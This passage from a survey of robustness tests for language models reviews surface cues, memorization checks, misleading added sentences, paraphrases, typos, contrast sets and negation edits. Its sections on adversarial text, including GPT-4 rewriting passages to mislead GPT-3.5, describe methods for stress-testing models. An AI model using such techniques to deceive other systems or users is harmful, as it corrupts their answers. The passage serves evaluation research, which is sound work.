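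The exception is Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and scores 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Perhaps reasoning helps a model infer more from the remaining words. But this is one model, tested on only 400 items per task and scored on its raw answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open whether other reasoning models would do the same.

### Memory or surface cues

If memory explained the high retention on MNLI, the models should be more familiar with MNLI than with ANLI. Three checks gave no sign of this:

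- Qwen3.8-27B had to guess a word that the researchers had hidden. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the item, it succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI.
- A statistic based on how improbable a model finds the rarest words of a text suggested that OLMo 3 32B was most familiar with two parts of ANLI. Their first sentences come from Wikipedia, so the model probably knew the source rather than the test.
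- The training data of an earlier OLMo model are public. They contained 13-word strings from 72% of the first sentences in the first part of ANLI, but from only 21% of those in MNLI. Long second sentences, which people wrote for the tests, hardly ever appeared (1% to 4%).

The researchers also compared items whose first sentence appeared in these data with the rest, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and edit. The difference was statistically significant in seven combinations, though not always in the same direction. About four would be significant by chance.

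The new items test more directly whether memory explains the models' advantage. Their first sentences come from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026, so no model could have seen the items. Two other LLMs wrote the second sentences, and 14 volunteers checked them. After the check, 168 items in MNLI style, 148 without the cues and 52 pairs from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles remained. On the new MNLI-style items, all eight models had an advantage about as large as on MNLI or larger, and larger than on the items without cues. If memory were responsible, they should have lost that advantage on the new MNLI-style items.

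When only nouns and verbs remained, the pattern reversed in all seven models tested. The main reason is probably words such as "not", "no" and "never". People who have to write a contradiction often just negate the first sentence, so these words predict the answer "contradiction". Of the new MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contain a negation, whereas none of the contradictions without cues do. In an invented example of what the two edits do to each kind, the first sentence is "The new wing opened in September", and both second sentences contradict it.

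| | Contradiction with a cue | Contradiction without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The new wing did not open in September | The new wing opened in March |
| No nouns | The new did not open in | The new opened in |
| Only nouns and verbs | wing did open September | wing opened March |

Removing the nouns leaves "not" in place but deletes the difference between September and March. Keeping only nouns and verbs does the opposite.

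The example also shows a weakness in the evidence, because "not" is both a surface cue and part of the sentence's meaning. A person making the best of the damaged text would also call the first noun-free version a contradiction and be misled by "wing did open September". We would therefore expect the same reversal from a model that relies on cues and from one that uses whatever meaning is left. The volunteers labeled only intact items, so there are no human scores on the damaged ones to settle the question.

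Removing the first sentence is a cleaner test, because "not" then has nothing to contradict. Six of the LLMs still kept 17% to 39% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, so the second sentence does contain usable cues. But three of the six (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer) kept more on ANLI than on MNLI, so these cues alone can't explain why those three did so much better on MNLI without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that models may also use cues their analysis didn't capture, such as words that the two sentences share.

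They conclude that surface cues are the main reason for high retention on familiar tests of this kind, and that such experiments "measure the benchmark as much as the model". This seems right even if some of the retained accuracy reflects partial comprehension, since the same models behave so differently on MNLI and ANLI. They don't claim that the models fail to understand the sentences, and all eight LLMs scored between 93% and 98% on the intact new items without cues.

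They also acknowledge several limits. Their search of the training data would miss paraphrased copies of the items, and they can't rule out that the models from other companies had memorized MNLI. They used one prompt per task and tested only in English. Most new items had a single annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English. The second sentences without cues were also longer than those in MNLI style, so cues weren't the only difference between the two sets.

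### From sentence pairs to passages

These results on LLMs all concern pairs of sentences, and the exact percentages don't transfer to tests like RACE. Writers of multiple-choice options don't have to produce contradictions, so negation is unlikely to be as strong a cue. The words an option shares with the passage matter more, and shuffling preserves that overlap while removing nouns does not. A passage also tends to repeat its main points, so removing one word does less damage.

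One retention figure can still have several causes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found another cause in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, five LLMs kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions, most likely because they had learned the answers in training.

The assumption that a model can't restore a damaged text is also less safe with LLMs. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within every word of short news texts, so that the golfer Jon Rahm became "oJn amRh". GPT-4 restored the sentences almost perfectly and kept 87.8% of its performance on multiple-choice questions about them. Most people would struggle with such a text, but a patient enough reader could unscramble it and recover its meaning.

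Models can sometimes recover shuffled text too. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) reports that shuffling the words of supporting facts hardly affected how well LLMs answered questions that required combining those facts, and mentions that the models might restore the order internally. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), Chen, Liao and colleagues shuffled the reasoning that three LLMs wrote for competition math problems, then had each model answer immediately from its own shuffled text. OLMo 3.1's accuracy stayed at 78%, while GPT-OSS's fell from 91% to 62%. On programming problems, shuffling cut OLMo's accuracy from 56% to almost zero.

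The reasoning about a math problem usually contains the final number, which a model can find even when the words are scrambled, but a program no longer works with its words out of order. Questions about a passage vary in the same way. "In which year did the reform begin?" may need only a date, but "Who paid whom?" depends on word order. The safest shuffled items for testing LLMs are therefore ones like Lena's breakfast, in which two different stories share the same words.

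## Rewording, misspellings and added text that should not change the answer

Shuffling or deleting words removes the meaning a reader needs, but rewording the passage, misspelling some words or adding a sentence should preserve it. If people still answer correctly after one of these meaning-preserving edits and a model doesn't, the model was relying on something other than what makes the answer right. But several of the most striking results come partly from items that the edit spoiled, or that researchers selected because a model got them wrong.

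### One misleading sentence

The best-known test of this kind predates BERT. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with SQuAD, where the model copies its answer from the passage. They didn't trust software to reword a passage without changing its meaning, so they left the passage alone and added a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't. They built it in four steps:

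1. Software altered the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. The software picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 rules turned the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
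4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others discarded sentences that contradicted the right answer.

The main version of the attack tested up to five added sentences per item on each model and kept the one that led to the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, average F1 (the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one) fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. One item asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage said that John Elway had won that game at age 38, and the added sentence gave the jersey number of a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". One model switched its answer from Elway to Dean.

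People's F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but mostly because the test kept the worst of up to five results, which made occasional mistakes count more. In a fairer version, which added one approved sentence at random, people scored 89.2%, a drop of 3.4 points, and the sixteen models averaged 46.6%, a drop of almost 29 points.

When the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Their successes also looked like word matching. The question shared a string of four words with the original passage in 41.5% of the items where one of these models still answered correctly, compared with 21.0% of the items where it failed. Adding ten-word nonsense strings tuned to each model lowered the four models' average F1 to 6.7%.

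Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that a model treats sentences with different meanings as equivalent. Rewording or misspelling a text tests for the opposite fault, in which a model treats texts with the same meaning as different, and a model can have either fault without the other.

### AdvRACE

Si and colleagues brought the idea to multiple choice in 2020 with AdvRACE, which consists of four altered copies of the RACE test set. Two of the copies change the text, and two replace the distractors:

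- Added sentences: Software changes the meaning of the question much as Jia and Liang did, attaches one of the item's own distractors and inserts the result at a random place in the passage. It then does the same with another distractor. In a story about Everett, who wants the town to pay for a skateboard park, one insertion claims that "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children".
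- Swapped letters: Two neighboring letters inside a word trade places, as in "pakring" for "parking". The software does this to content words of at least four letters in the question, and to those in the passage that also occur in the question or the options. It alters about 7% of all words.
- Extracted distractors: A program copies three new distractors from the passage. To build it, the researchers inserted the right answers into training passages and taught an ALBERT model to find them. On test passages, which contain no inserted answer, the program picks out whatever looks most like one. The researchers kept three of its top 20 guesses that shared few words with each other or with the right answer.
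- Generated distractors: A text-generating model, trained on distractors from real exams, writes three new ones.

Four fine-tuned encoders then took all the tests after training on ordinary RACE items. The table gives accuracy, with retention in brackets.

| Test set | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Added sentences | 25.5 (1%) | 54.1 (53%) | 62.3 (64%) | 69.2 (72%) | 89.8 |
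| Swapped letters | 48.8 (55%) | 63.4 (70%) | 69.4 (76%) | 73.0 (79%) | 94.0 |
| Extracted distractors | 32.9 (18%) | 44.0 (35%) | 48.8 (41%) | 52.0 (44%) | 95.9 |
| Generated distractors | 56.3 (72%) | 64.7 (72%) | 68.9 (75%) | 70.9 (75%) | 93.9 |

The human scores come from professional annotators, who judged at most one of the 50 items in each set to be unanswerable. The percentages for three of the altered sets match scores out of 49, so they seem to exclude the unanswerable item. Si and colleagues looked at the annotators' mistakes and attributed them to ordinary misreading rather than the edits.

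The models differed most on the added sentences. BERT's accuracy fell to chance, while ALBERT kept nearly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. For the other three models, distractors extracted from the passage lowered accuracy more than any other change. The models evidently favored wording taken directly from the passage, as one would expect if they had learned that distractors on RACE are usually less relevant than the right answer.

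### Distractors that may be right

That last result is open to some doubt because the extraction program had learned to find correct answers, so the phrases it ranked highest may be close to correct. The filter removed phrases that shared words with the correct option, but not those that expressed the same idea in different words.

Some of the examples that Si and colleagues print in their appendix suggest that this happened:

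| Question | Right answer according to the key | New distractor |
|---|---|---|
| What did the author's father advise him to do? | earn money to get what he wants | work |
| Why did Alex come home in tears? | he failed in the Chinese exam | "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test |
| What can patients with rare diseases do through social networking? | get emotional comfort | find other people online |
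| What is the main purpose of the passage? | to introduce a new business model | sustainable development |

The questions are reworded here. The father tells his son that having a job is a good way to save up for things, so "work" is a good summary of his advice. Alex cries because of the zeroes, and that option's only fault is that it doesn't fit the grammar of the original question. The passage on rare diseases says social networking helps patients connect with each other and feel less alone, which supports both options. "Sustainable development" names the topic, not a purpose, so it is the easiest of the four to reject.

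The annotators still chose the intended answer 95.9% of the time, and they could have reported items with several correct options. They probably picked the better of two acceptable answers, as people do in exams. With so few items, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. Even at 86%, doubtful items would explain less than half of ALBERT's 34-point drop. The result is good evidence that ALBERT was drawn to phrases from the passage, but weaker evidence that it misread the passage each time, since choosing "work" requires some idea of what the father said.

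### Training on altered items

An obvious way to stop added sentences from misleading a model is to train it on items that contain them. Si and colleagues altered a quarter of RACE's training items in this way, added them to the ordinary items and trained RoBERTa on both. Its accuracy on the attack rose from 62.3% to 88.0%, which was higher than its accuracy on ordinary items and made the researchers suspicious.

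They therefore built a diagnostic set that also adds the question and an option to the passage, but leaves the question unchanged and uses the correct option. The passage about Everett would now state outright that he was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to provide money for a skateboard park. This should make the item easier for anyone who reads the passage.

| Training data for RoBERTa | Ordinary RACE (%) | Added misleading sentences (%) | Diagnostic set (%) |
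|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items only | 83.7 | 62.3 | 95.8 |
| Plus items with added sentences | 82.1 | 88.0 | 19.7 |
| Plus all four kinds of altered item | 81.0 | 88.0 | 11.3 |

A model that ignored the new sentence would have scored about 82% on the diagnostic set, and one that guessed would have scored 25%. The retrained models scored below 25%. They had learned the reverse of the old surface cue: if a sentence resembles the question and contains one of the options, that option is wrong.

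Training on the new distractors also raised scores, from 48.8% to 89.4% for extracted distractors and from 68.9% to 86.5% for generated ones. But RoBERTa could often pick the right answer without the passage or question, because an answer written by a teacher stands out among three phrases produced by software. When the researchers trained and tested it on the options alone, it scored 73.8% with extracted distractors and 83.7% with generated ones, compared with 39.8% on the original options.

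Jia and Liang had seen the same thing in 2017. Training the older network BiDAF on their misleading sentences raised its F1 on passages containing such sentences from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained network scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject particular names. More variety in the training data may help. *Power in Numbers* (2024) reports that a small encoder trained with four or five misleading sentences per passage also handled other numbers of added sentences, but not a misleading sentence placed at the beginning.

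A high score on an altered test is therefore weak evidence of understanding if the model was trained on the same alteration. This applies to LLMs too, because their developers can train them on any published attack.

### Paraphrases that lose the answer

Si and colleagues also planned a set of reworded passages for AdvRACE. They made it with a program that rewrites sentences according to grammatical templates, and the four encoders lost 9 to 12 points on it. But the annotators marked 15 of 50 items as unanswerable, 13 of them because key information was missing, so the researchers left the set out.

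By a rough calculation, the set would have been misleading, because damaged items could explain the entire drop in ALBERT's score. If 30% of the items were unanswerable, and ALBERT could only guess at those but did as well as usual on the rest, it would score 0.7 × 86.0 + 0.3 × 25, or about 68%, which is lower than the 73.7% it actually scored. Damaged items could also explain the entire drop for each of the other three encoders.

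Si and colleagues rejected another set because they had made it with a search program that replaced words in the test items and kept the replacements that fooled RoBERTa. RoBERTa lost 13 points on this set, but BERT, XLNet and ALBERT lost only four to six, so more than half of RoBERTa's loss was specific to that model.

Both problems affect a later paraphrased test set with much larger reported drops. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, reworded SQuAD passages by machine-translating them into another language and back. RoBERTa's F1 fell by only about 2% of its original score when the other language was Spanish, French, German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish. It fell by 13% with Vietnamese and 20% with Hindi, probably because translation lost more of the meaning.

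The researchers then sampled 247 items that RoBERTa had answered correctly before the rewording and incorrectly afterwards, and gave the reworded passages to people. In 181 cases the people couldn't find the right answer either. In another 13, RoBERTa's supposedly wrong answer was reasonable. For example, one reworded passage still mentioned that Kenya is in Africa and lies on the equator, and RoBERTa answered "on the equator" when asked where Kenya is. That left 53 real failures, or 21% of the sample.

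One reworded passage concerned Joseph Willard, a president of Harvard. In the original sentence, a colleague died in 1803 and Willard died "a year later, in 1804". In the reworded version, Willard still dies a year later, but "1804" has moved to a clause about the struggle over the succession. People worked out that Willard died in 1804, while RoBERTa answered 1803.

For the final test set, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 pick items from RoBERTa's failures, which gave 158 questions. Judging by the human labels, about 69% of its picks were sound, so roughly three in ten may be faulty. Five other encoders lost between 41.5% and 50.2% of their F1 on this set. These results show that items on which one encoder fails after rewording are often hard for similar encoders, but they don't support the study's conclusion that such systems are far from real language understanding. The 2% drops on unselected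 passages are a much better estimate of how often a decent paraphrase misled RoBERTa, though even they include spoiled items.

In a larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword each question of six tests in five ways and gave the reworded questions to 34 LLMs. The tests included 11,938 questions from RACE. Scores fell significantly overall, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The RACE scores may not measure reading comprehension, however, because the prompt described in the paper contains a question and its options but no passage. No model scored above 74% on the original RACE questions, which is far below the usual level for that test. If the models never received the passages, the experiment tested how rewording affects educated guesses.

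### Changes that Wikipedia's editors made

Machine-made paraphrases can be clumsy in ways that real texts are not. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) instead used edits made by people. Many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles. The researchers searched these histories for the passages in nine datasets and replaced each with the version that followed the next edit. They kept a question only if its answer still occurred in the new text.

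The edits had little effect on the scores of sixteen fine-tuned encoders. On the two versions of SQuAD, their F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.5%, and by at most 3.1% on questions that have an answer. The purpose of an edit mattered little, since style corrections caused failures and vandalism sometimes helped. Its location mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the items that all encoders still got right, but in only 34.5% of those that at least one encoder newly got wrong.

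Wu and colleagues built two small challenge sets from the encoders' failures to see whether stronger models would make the same mistakes. On the first, with 234 questions, GPT-4o's answers contained the right phrase 93.2% of the time with the old passages and 85.9% with the new ones. On the second, with 442 questions, its score fell from 80.1% to 75.1%. Smaller LLMs mostly lost more, in one case 28% of the original score.

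People checked 210 failures and confirmed that 86% were real, meaning that a reader could still find the answer. That is far better than the 21% for machine translation, but about one failure in seven still came from a spoiled question. GPT-4o's drop on the first set amounts to only 17 questions out of 234, so if the challenge set contains spoiled questions at a similar rate, they could account for much of that drop.

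Thirteen LLMs were also tested on altered versions of the other seven datasets. The average loss ranged from 4% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, to 22% on DROP, where many answers require counting or arithmetic. Wu and colleagues interpret the DROP result as evidence that the edits impair numerical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that some of the old answers may no longer be correct, because an editor who corrects a figure can change the result of a calculation. The old answer may still appear somewhere in the passage by coincidence, so checking that it occurs in the text works poorly for calculated numbers, though it works well for copied phrases.

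### Text written to mislead LLMs

Misleading sentences like those that fooled the networks of 2017 also worked on early LLMs, though somewhat less well. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit 600 passages from SQuAD and NewsQA, a similar test based on news articles. GPT-4 added a sentence or two that answered a slightly different question, moved words that also appeared in the question away from the right answer, and reworded the text around that answer. At each step, GPT-3.5 answered several versions, and the researchers kept the one that misled it most. They then checked the passages by hand, discarded 110 in which the answer had changed, and named the remaining 490 items ShortcutQA.

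On the SQuAD part, the share of answers that contained the right phrase fell from 83.4% to 42.9% for GPT-3.5, from 86.2% to 72.0% for Google's PaLM 2, and from 95.6% to 75.7% for GPT-4, which had made the edits. GPT-3.5's drop is inflated because its mistakes had guided the editing.

A control experiment shows that the misleading content explains only part of GPT-4's drop in score. Levy and colleagues told GPT-4 to extend the same passages and reword the answer's sentence without trying to mislead. GPT-4 then scored 85.8%, about halfway between its scores on the original and misleading versions. Damaged passages may have lowered this score, since 18% of the targeted edits had spoiled the item before the manual check. This result also matters for other studies, because most compare a misleading edit only with the untouched original.

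Later experiments add whole paragraphs or documents. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding four paragraphs that pointed to a plausible wrong answer lowered GPT-4's F1 by 14 points. *MUDDLE* (2026) tested newer models by adding up to four documents. Unrelated documents made little difference to GPT-5 mini, but four documents on the same topic lowered its accuracy significantly. Grok 4.3 was also affected, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy, so related text evidently no longer distracts all models.

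### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test of small changes is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2026), which altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests in 15 ways and gave them to eight models. Only LogiQA has passages. The other five test knowledge, science or math, so the results concern reading in the broad sense of handling the wording of a question.

The table shows average accuracy on the six tests for six of the models and four of the edits. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

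| Model | Original | Typos | Words like "the" and "of" dropped | Quotation marks around the prompt | Sentence structure changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 62.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
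| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

Rewording made almost no difference to most models. GPT-5 was the exception, but it also lost 3.7 points when only extra space was added around punctuation marks, so the new wording may not have caused its drop. Romanou and colleagues point out that rewording by an LLM (here GPT-4o) might make questions easier by putting them into the standard language that models handle best.

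Typos lowered every model's score, but the software gave each word a 50% chance of a typo by default. The much lighter edits that Yu and colleagues made to French text lowered two models' scores by only about 1.3 points. Typos also affect models differently than people, because models process text in tokens and a typo can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. Failing to recognize a misspelled word is a weakness, but a different one from relying on surface cues.

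The software added five quotation marks to the beginning of the text and five to the end. These should be harmless to any reader, but they halved the score of Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the model scored 10.7%, far below what guessing would give. Most likely, many of its replies contained no answer in the required format, and the software counted them as wrong.

To check that the edits preserved the meaning, the researchers used GPT-5 to review 2,400 items with the four riskiest kinds of edit, including typos. It flagged only five (0.2%) as having lost necessary information. Three experts labeled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. But if GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the disagreements must be items that the experts considered damaged. The true share could then be closer to 6% than to 0.2%, which might account for a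 few points of the drops in scores. Nobody measured how well people do on the altered questions, and people would surely make some extra mistakes on a text with half its words misspelled.

Reasoning in writing only slightly reduced the effect of word-level edits on Claude Opus 4.5. Three kinds of edit lowered its score by 2.8 points without reasoning and by 2.4 points with it.

Brittlebench also has a measure of how much a model's results depend on the version of a question. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of versions of item *i* that the model gets right, and *p* its overall accuracy. The total variance of its results, *p*(1 − *p*), is the sum of two parts, the variance of *p*ᵢ between items and the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) within items. The brittleness score is the share that comes from within items:

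brittleness = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*(1 − *p*)

The score is 0 if the model gets the same items right in every version, and 1 if every item is equally likely to be right and only the version affects whether the model answers correctly. It was around one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for Claude and GPT-5.

These figures depend heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of the items right in every version and the remaining 10% right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 95% and its brittleness 53%. Another model gets 70% right in every version, 20% wrong in every version, and the remaining 10% right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 75% and its brittleness only 13%, although its answers vary on just as many items. Romanou and colleagues recognize this effect for whole tests, and attribute high brittleness on MMLU to most models now doing well on it. They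 also ran each version only once, so the score includes answers that would have changed even if the text had stayed the same.

### Comparing older and newer models

At first sight, the drops have shrunk a good deal since 2017.

| Study | Model | Edit | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang, 2017 | Average of 16 networks | Worst of up to five misleading sentences | 75.4 | 36.4 | 52% |
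| Jia and Liang, 2017 | Average of 16 networks | One misleading sentence at random | 75.4 | 46.6 | 38% |
| Si and colleagues, 2020 | ALBERT | Two misleading sentences | 86.0 | 69.2 | 20% |
| Levy and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Misleading text and rewording | 95.6 | 75.7 | 21% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Wikipedia edits that misled encoders | 93.2 | 85.9 | 8% |
| Romanou and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Typos | 74.0 | 64.7 | 13% |
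| Romanou and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Typos | 78.6 | 74.4 | 5% |

The scores in this table can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. They measure word overlap for the 2017 networks, the presence of the right phrase for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and correct choices for the others. Random guessing earns a substantial score only on the last measure, and a relative drop doesn't account for that. The edits also differ in kind and strength. A misleading sentence suggests a specific wrong answer, whereas typos only make the text harder to process.

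The selection of items also biases the comparison, usually against the older model. GPT-3.5's mistakes influenced which items went into ShortcutQA, and encoders' mistakes influenced which went into the Wikipedia challenge sets, so a newer model would seem more robust on both even if it were no better. Newer models may be at a disadvantage because SQuAD and RACE have been online for years. A model that remembers the original items would lose that help when the text changes, even if it reads both versions equally well.

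Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, provided that the edits were not based on any model's errors. AdvRACE's added sentences meet this condition. BERT and ALBERT, which came out about a year apart, took the same test under the same conditions, and BERT kept 1% of its above-chance accuracy while ALBERT kept 72%. This is solid evidence that the tendency to be misled by a sentence containing the right words can be much weaker from one model to the next. The pattern in Brittlebench is less regular. Typos lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 9.3 points and that of the 32-billion-parameter version by 7.5, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost as much as the smallest Qwen.

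## Small edits that change the right answer

A model could pass every test of rewording, typos or added text by ignoring whatever the researchers changed. Suppose a passage begins "Nora missed the last ferry home to the island", and the question is where Nora slept. The answer is "on the mainland", and misspelling "ferry" doesn't change it, so a model that ignores the misspelling can still answer correctly. But if the sentence becomes "Nora almost missed the last ferry home to the island", the answer is "on the island", and a model that ignores "almost" gets it wrong. Only one word has been added, so most surface cues still favor the old answer.

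Overall accuracy can hide how often a model fails on such edits. Suppose a model answers all 100 original items correctly but only 50 of their edited versions. Its accuracy over the 200 items is 75%, but its pair consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both versions right, is only 50%. If the model repeated its original answer on all 50 items it missed, it probably ignored the edits, whereas if it chose various other answers, the edits may just have made the items harder.

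*SciClaimEval* (2026), a test of claims from scientific papers, found lower scores for pairs of claims than for single claims in every case. The paper suggests that a model that gets only one claim in a pair right doesn't truly understand the evidence. That may be true, but a few scattered mistakes would also make the pair scores lower.

### Contrast sets written by experts

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, five of which test reading. The editors were language researchers, and in most cases they had created the dataset themselves. They listed the abilities the dataset was supposed to test, drew items from its test set, and changed each item in a way that involved one of those abilities.

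For DROP, the editors looked for patterns that made the original questions too easy. Questions about which of two events came first usually named the events in the same order as the passage, so the editors swapped the events in the question, moved them in the passage or exchanged their dates. They also changed "shortest" to "longest" and made some questions require more steps.

Procedures for checking the edits varied by dataset. For BoolQ, one person wrote the new questions and another verified them. For two of the reading datasets, researchers who had not written the edits also answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each.

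| Dataset | Model | Original | Edited | All versions right | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (numbers and dates) | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Quoref (who "he" or "she" is) | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a cause to a new case) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
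| MC-TACO (how long or how often) | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – | – |

The scores for DROP and Quoref measure word overlap, and the others count correct answers. The consistency figures aren't comparable across rows, because BoolQ has about five edited questions per original and ROPES has only one.

On ROPES, the model lost 15 points and people lost three, so harder or faulty items explain little of the model's drop. On Quoref, people lost almost seven points, nearly half as much as the model. Some Quoref edits add a step, such as asking for a person's nationality instead of their name, which could make an item harder for anyone.

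On DROP, added steps seem to be less of a problem than other edits. In a sample of 100 edited items, the model scored 67.5% where the editors had added steps, 53.2% where they had reversed a word such as "shortest", and 47.3% where they had reordered events. The last group has only 25 items, but its low score is what one would expect if the model had learned to rely on the order of the passage.

In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) used an even smaller edit. One of their questions asks which of two films came out earlier, and the passage dates them to 1932 and 2003. Replacing "earlier" with "later" reverses the answer. The researchers also measured which words most influenced the answers of five encoders. The larger encoders were more likely to use the relevant words when making comparisons, but not when working out whom a pronoun referred to. Even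 the larger encoders generalized poorly, and the researchers concluded that these models had learned particular wordings rather than how to compare.

### Football reports in which a goal almost happened

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, used software to generate both the passages and the edits, so they didn't need human editors. Their program first generates the events of an imaginary football match and then writes the report from templates, so the correct answer is always known.

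In one report, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23. The question is who scored the farthest goal. The program then changes the first sentence in one of six ways, for example so that Daniel "almost" scored, "couldn't" score or "was prevented from" scoring, and the correct answer becomes Collins.

The encoders were trained on other kinds of text and might have failed simply because football reports were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore added a control version that omits the sentence about Daniel and whose answer is also Collins. Their score is the share of altered reports that a model answered correctly, counting only those for which it had also answered both the original and the control correctly.

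On 4,200 sets of three reports, the models averaged 19%. BERT's base version scored 13%, the two largest versions of ALBERT averaged 27%, and the best single result was 40%. On a sample of 100 altered reports, people scored 87%. The models did worst on adverbs such as "almost" (14%).

When a model got the altered report wrong, it repeated the original answer 82% of the time. If the errors had come from unfamiliar text, the wrong answers would have varied more, so this is strong evidence that the encoders made little use of the added words.

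This may be because the training questions rarely depended on adverbs of this kind. The adverbs appeared in 5% to 22% of the passages in the four training datasets, but when the researchers examined 647 questions whose answers appeared near such an adverb, they found only one where it changed the answer. A model could therefore ignore "almost" throughout its training with very little loss of accuracy.

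BERT could learn to take account of these words. After training on 12,000 original reports and their altered versions, it scored 98% on new reports written from different templates. Part of that score came from regularities in the program's output, since a BERT trained with the words of the questions hidden still got 28% of the altered reports right, compared with 5% for random guessing. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) similarly reports that encoders exceeded 99% on several parts of two tests of negation in sentence pairs after training on those tests. As with AdvRACE, such scores show that a model has learned one kind of edit, which may not help it with others.

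### Negated statements in CondaQA

CondaQA uses real passages and a much wider range of negation. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, started from Wikipedia passages that contained one of more than 200 negative expressions, including "illegal", "in the absence of" and "not". Crowdworkers edited the negated statement in each passage in three ways:

- They reworded it without changing its meaning.
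- They changed what it negated. For example, a passage says that a new emperor could not use his powers until he came of age, and the edited version says that he could not use them once he came of age.
- They removed the negation, so that the event did happen.

The same workers wrote questions about what the original statement implied and answered them for all four versions. Nearly all the answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". Five other people then answered each test question, and the researchers generally kept the question only if at least four agreed. Changing the scope of the negation changed 70.6% of the answers, and removing the negation changed 77.7%.

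The table shows accuracy on single items, followed by the share of groups in which every answer was right.

| Reader | Accuracy | All four versions | Original and rewording | Original and new scope | Original and no negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 47.8 | 1.4 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 46.3 | 2.2 | 44.2 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 42.2 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
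| InstructGPT, with written reasoning | 66.3 | 27.3 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 44.9 |
| People | 91.9 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 |

Even after training on CondaQA, BERT did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. UnifiedQA, a larger model trained on 20 question-answering datasets, answered 73.3% of single items correctly. It got both the original and its rewording right about as often, so when it missed one, it must usually have missed the other too. For the other two edits, it got both versions right close to 54% of the time, the rate expected if its mistakes were unrelated (0.733²).

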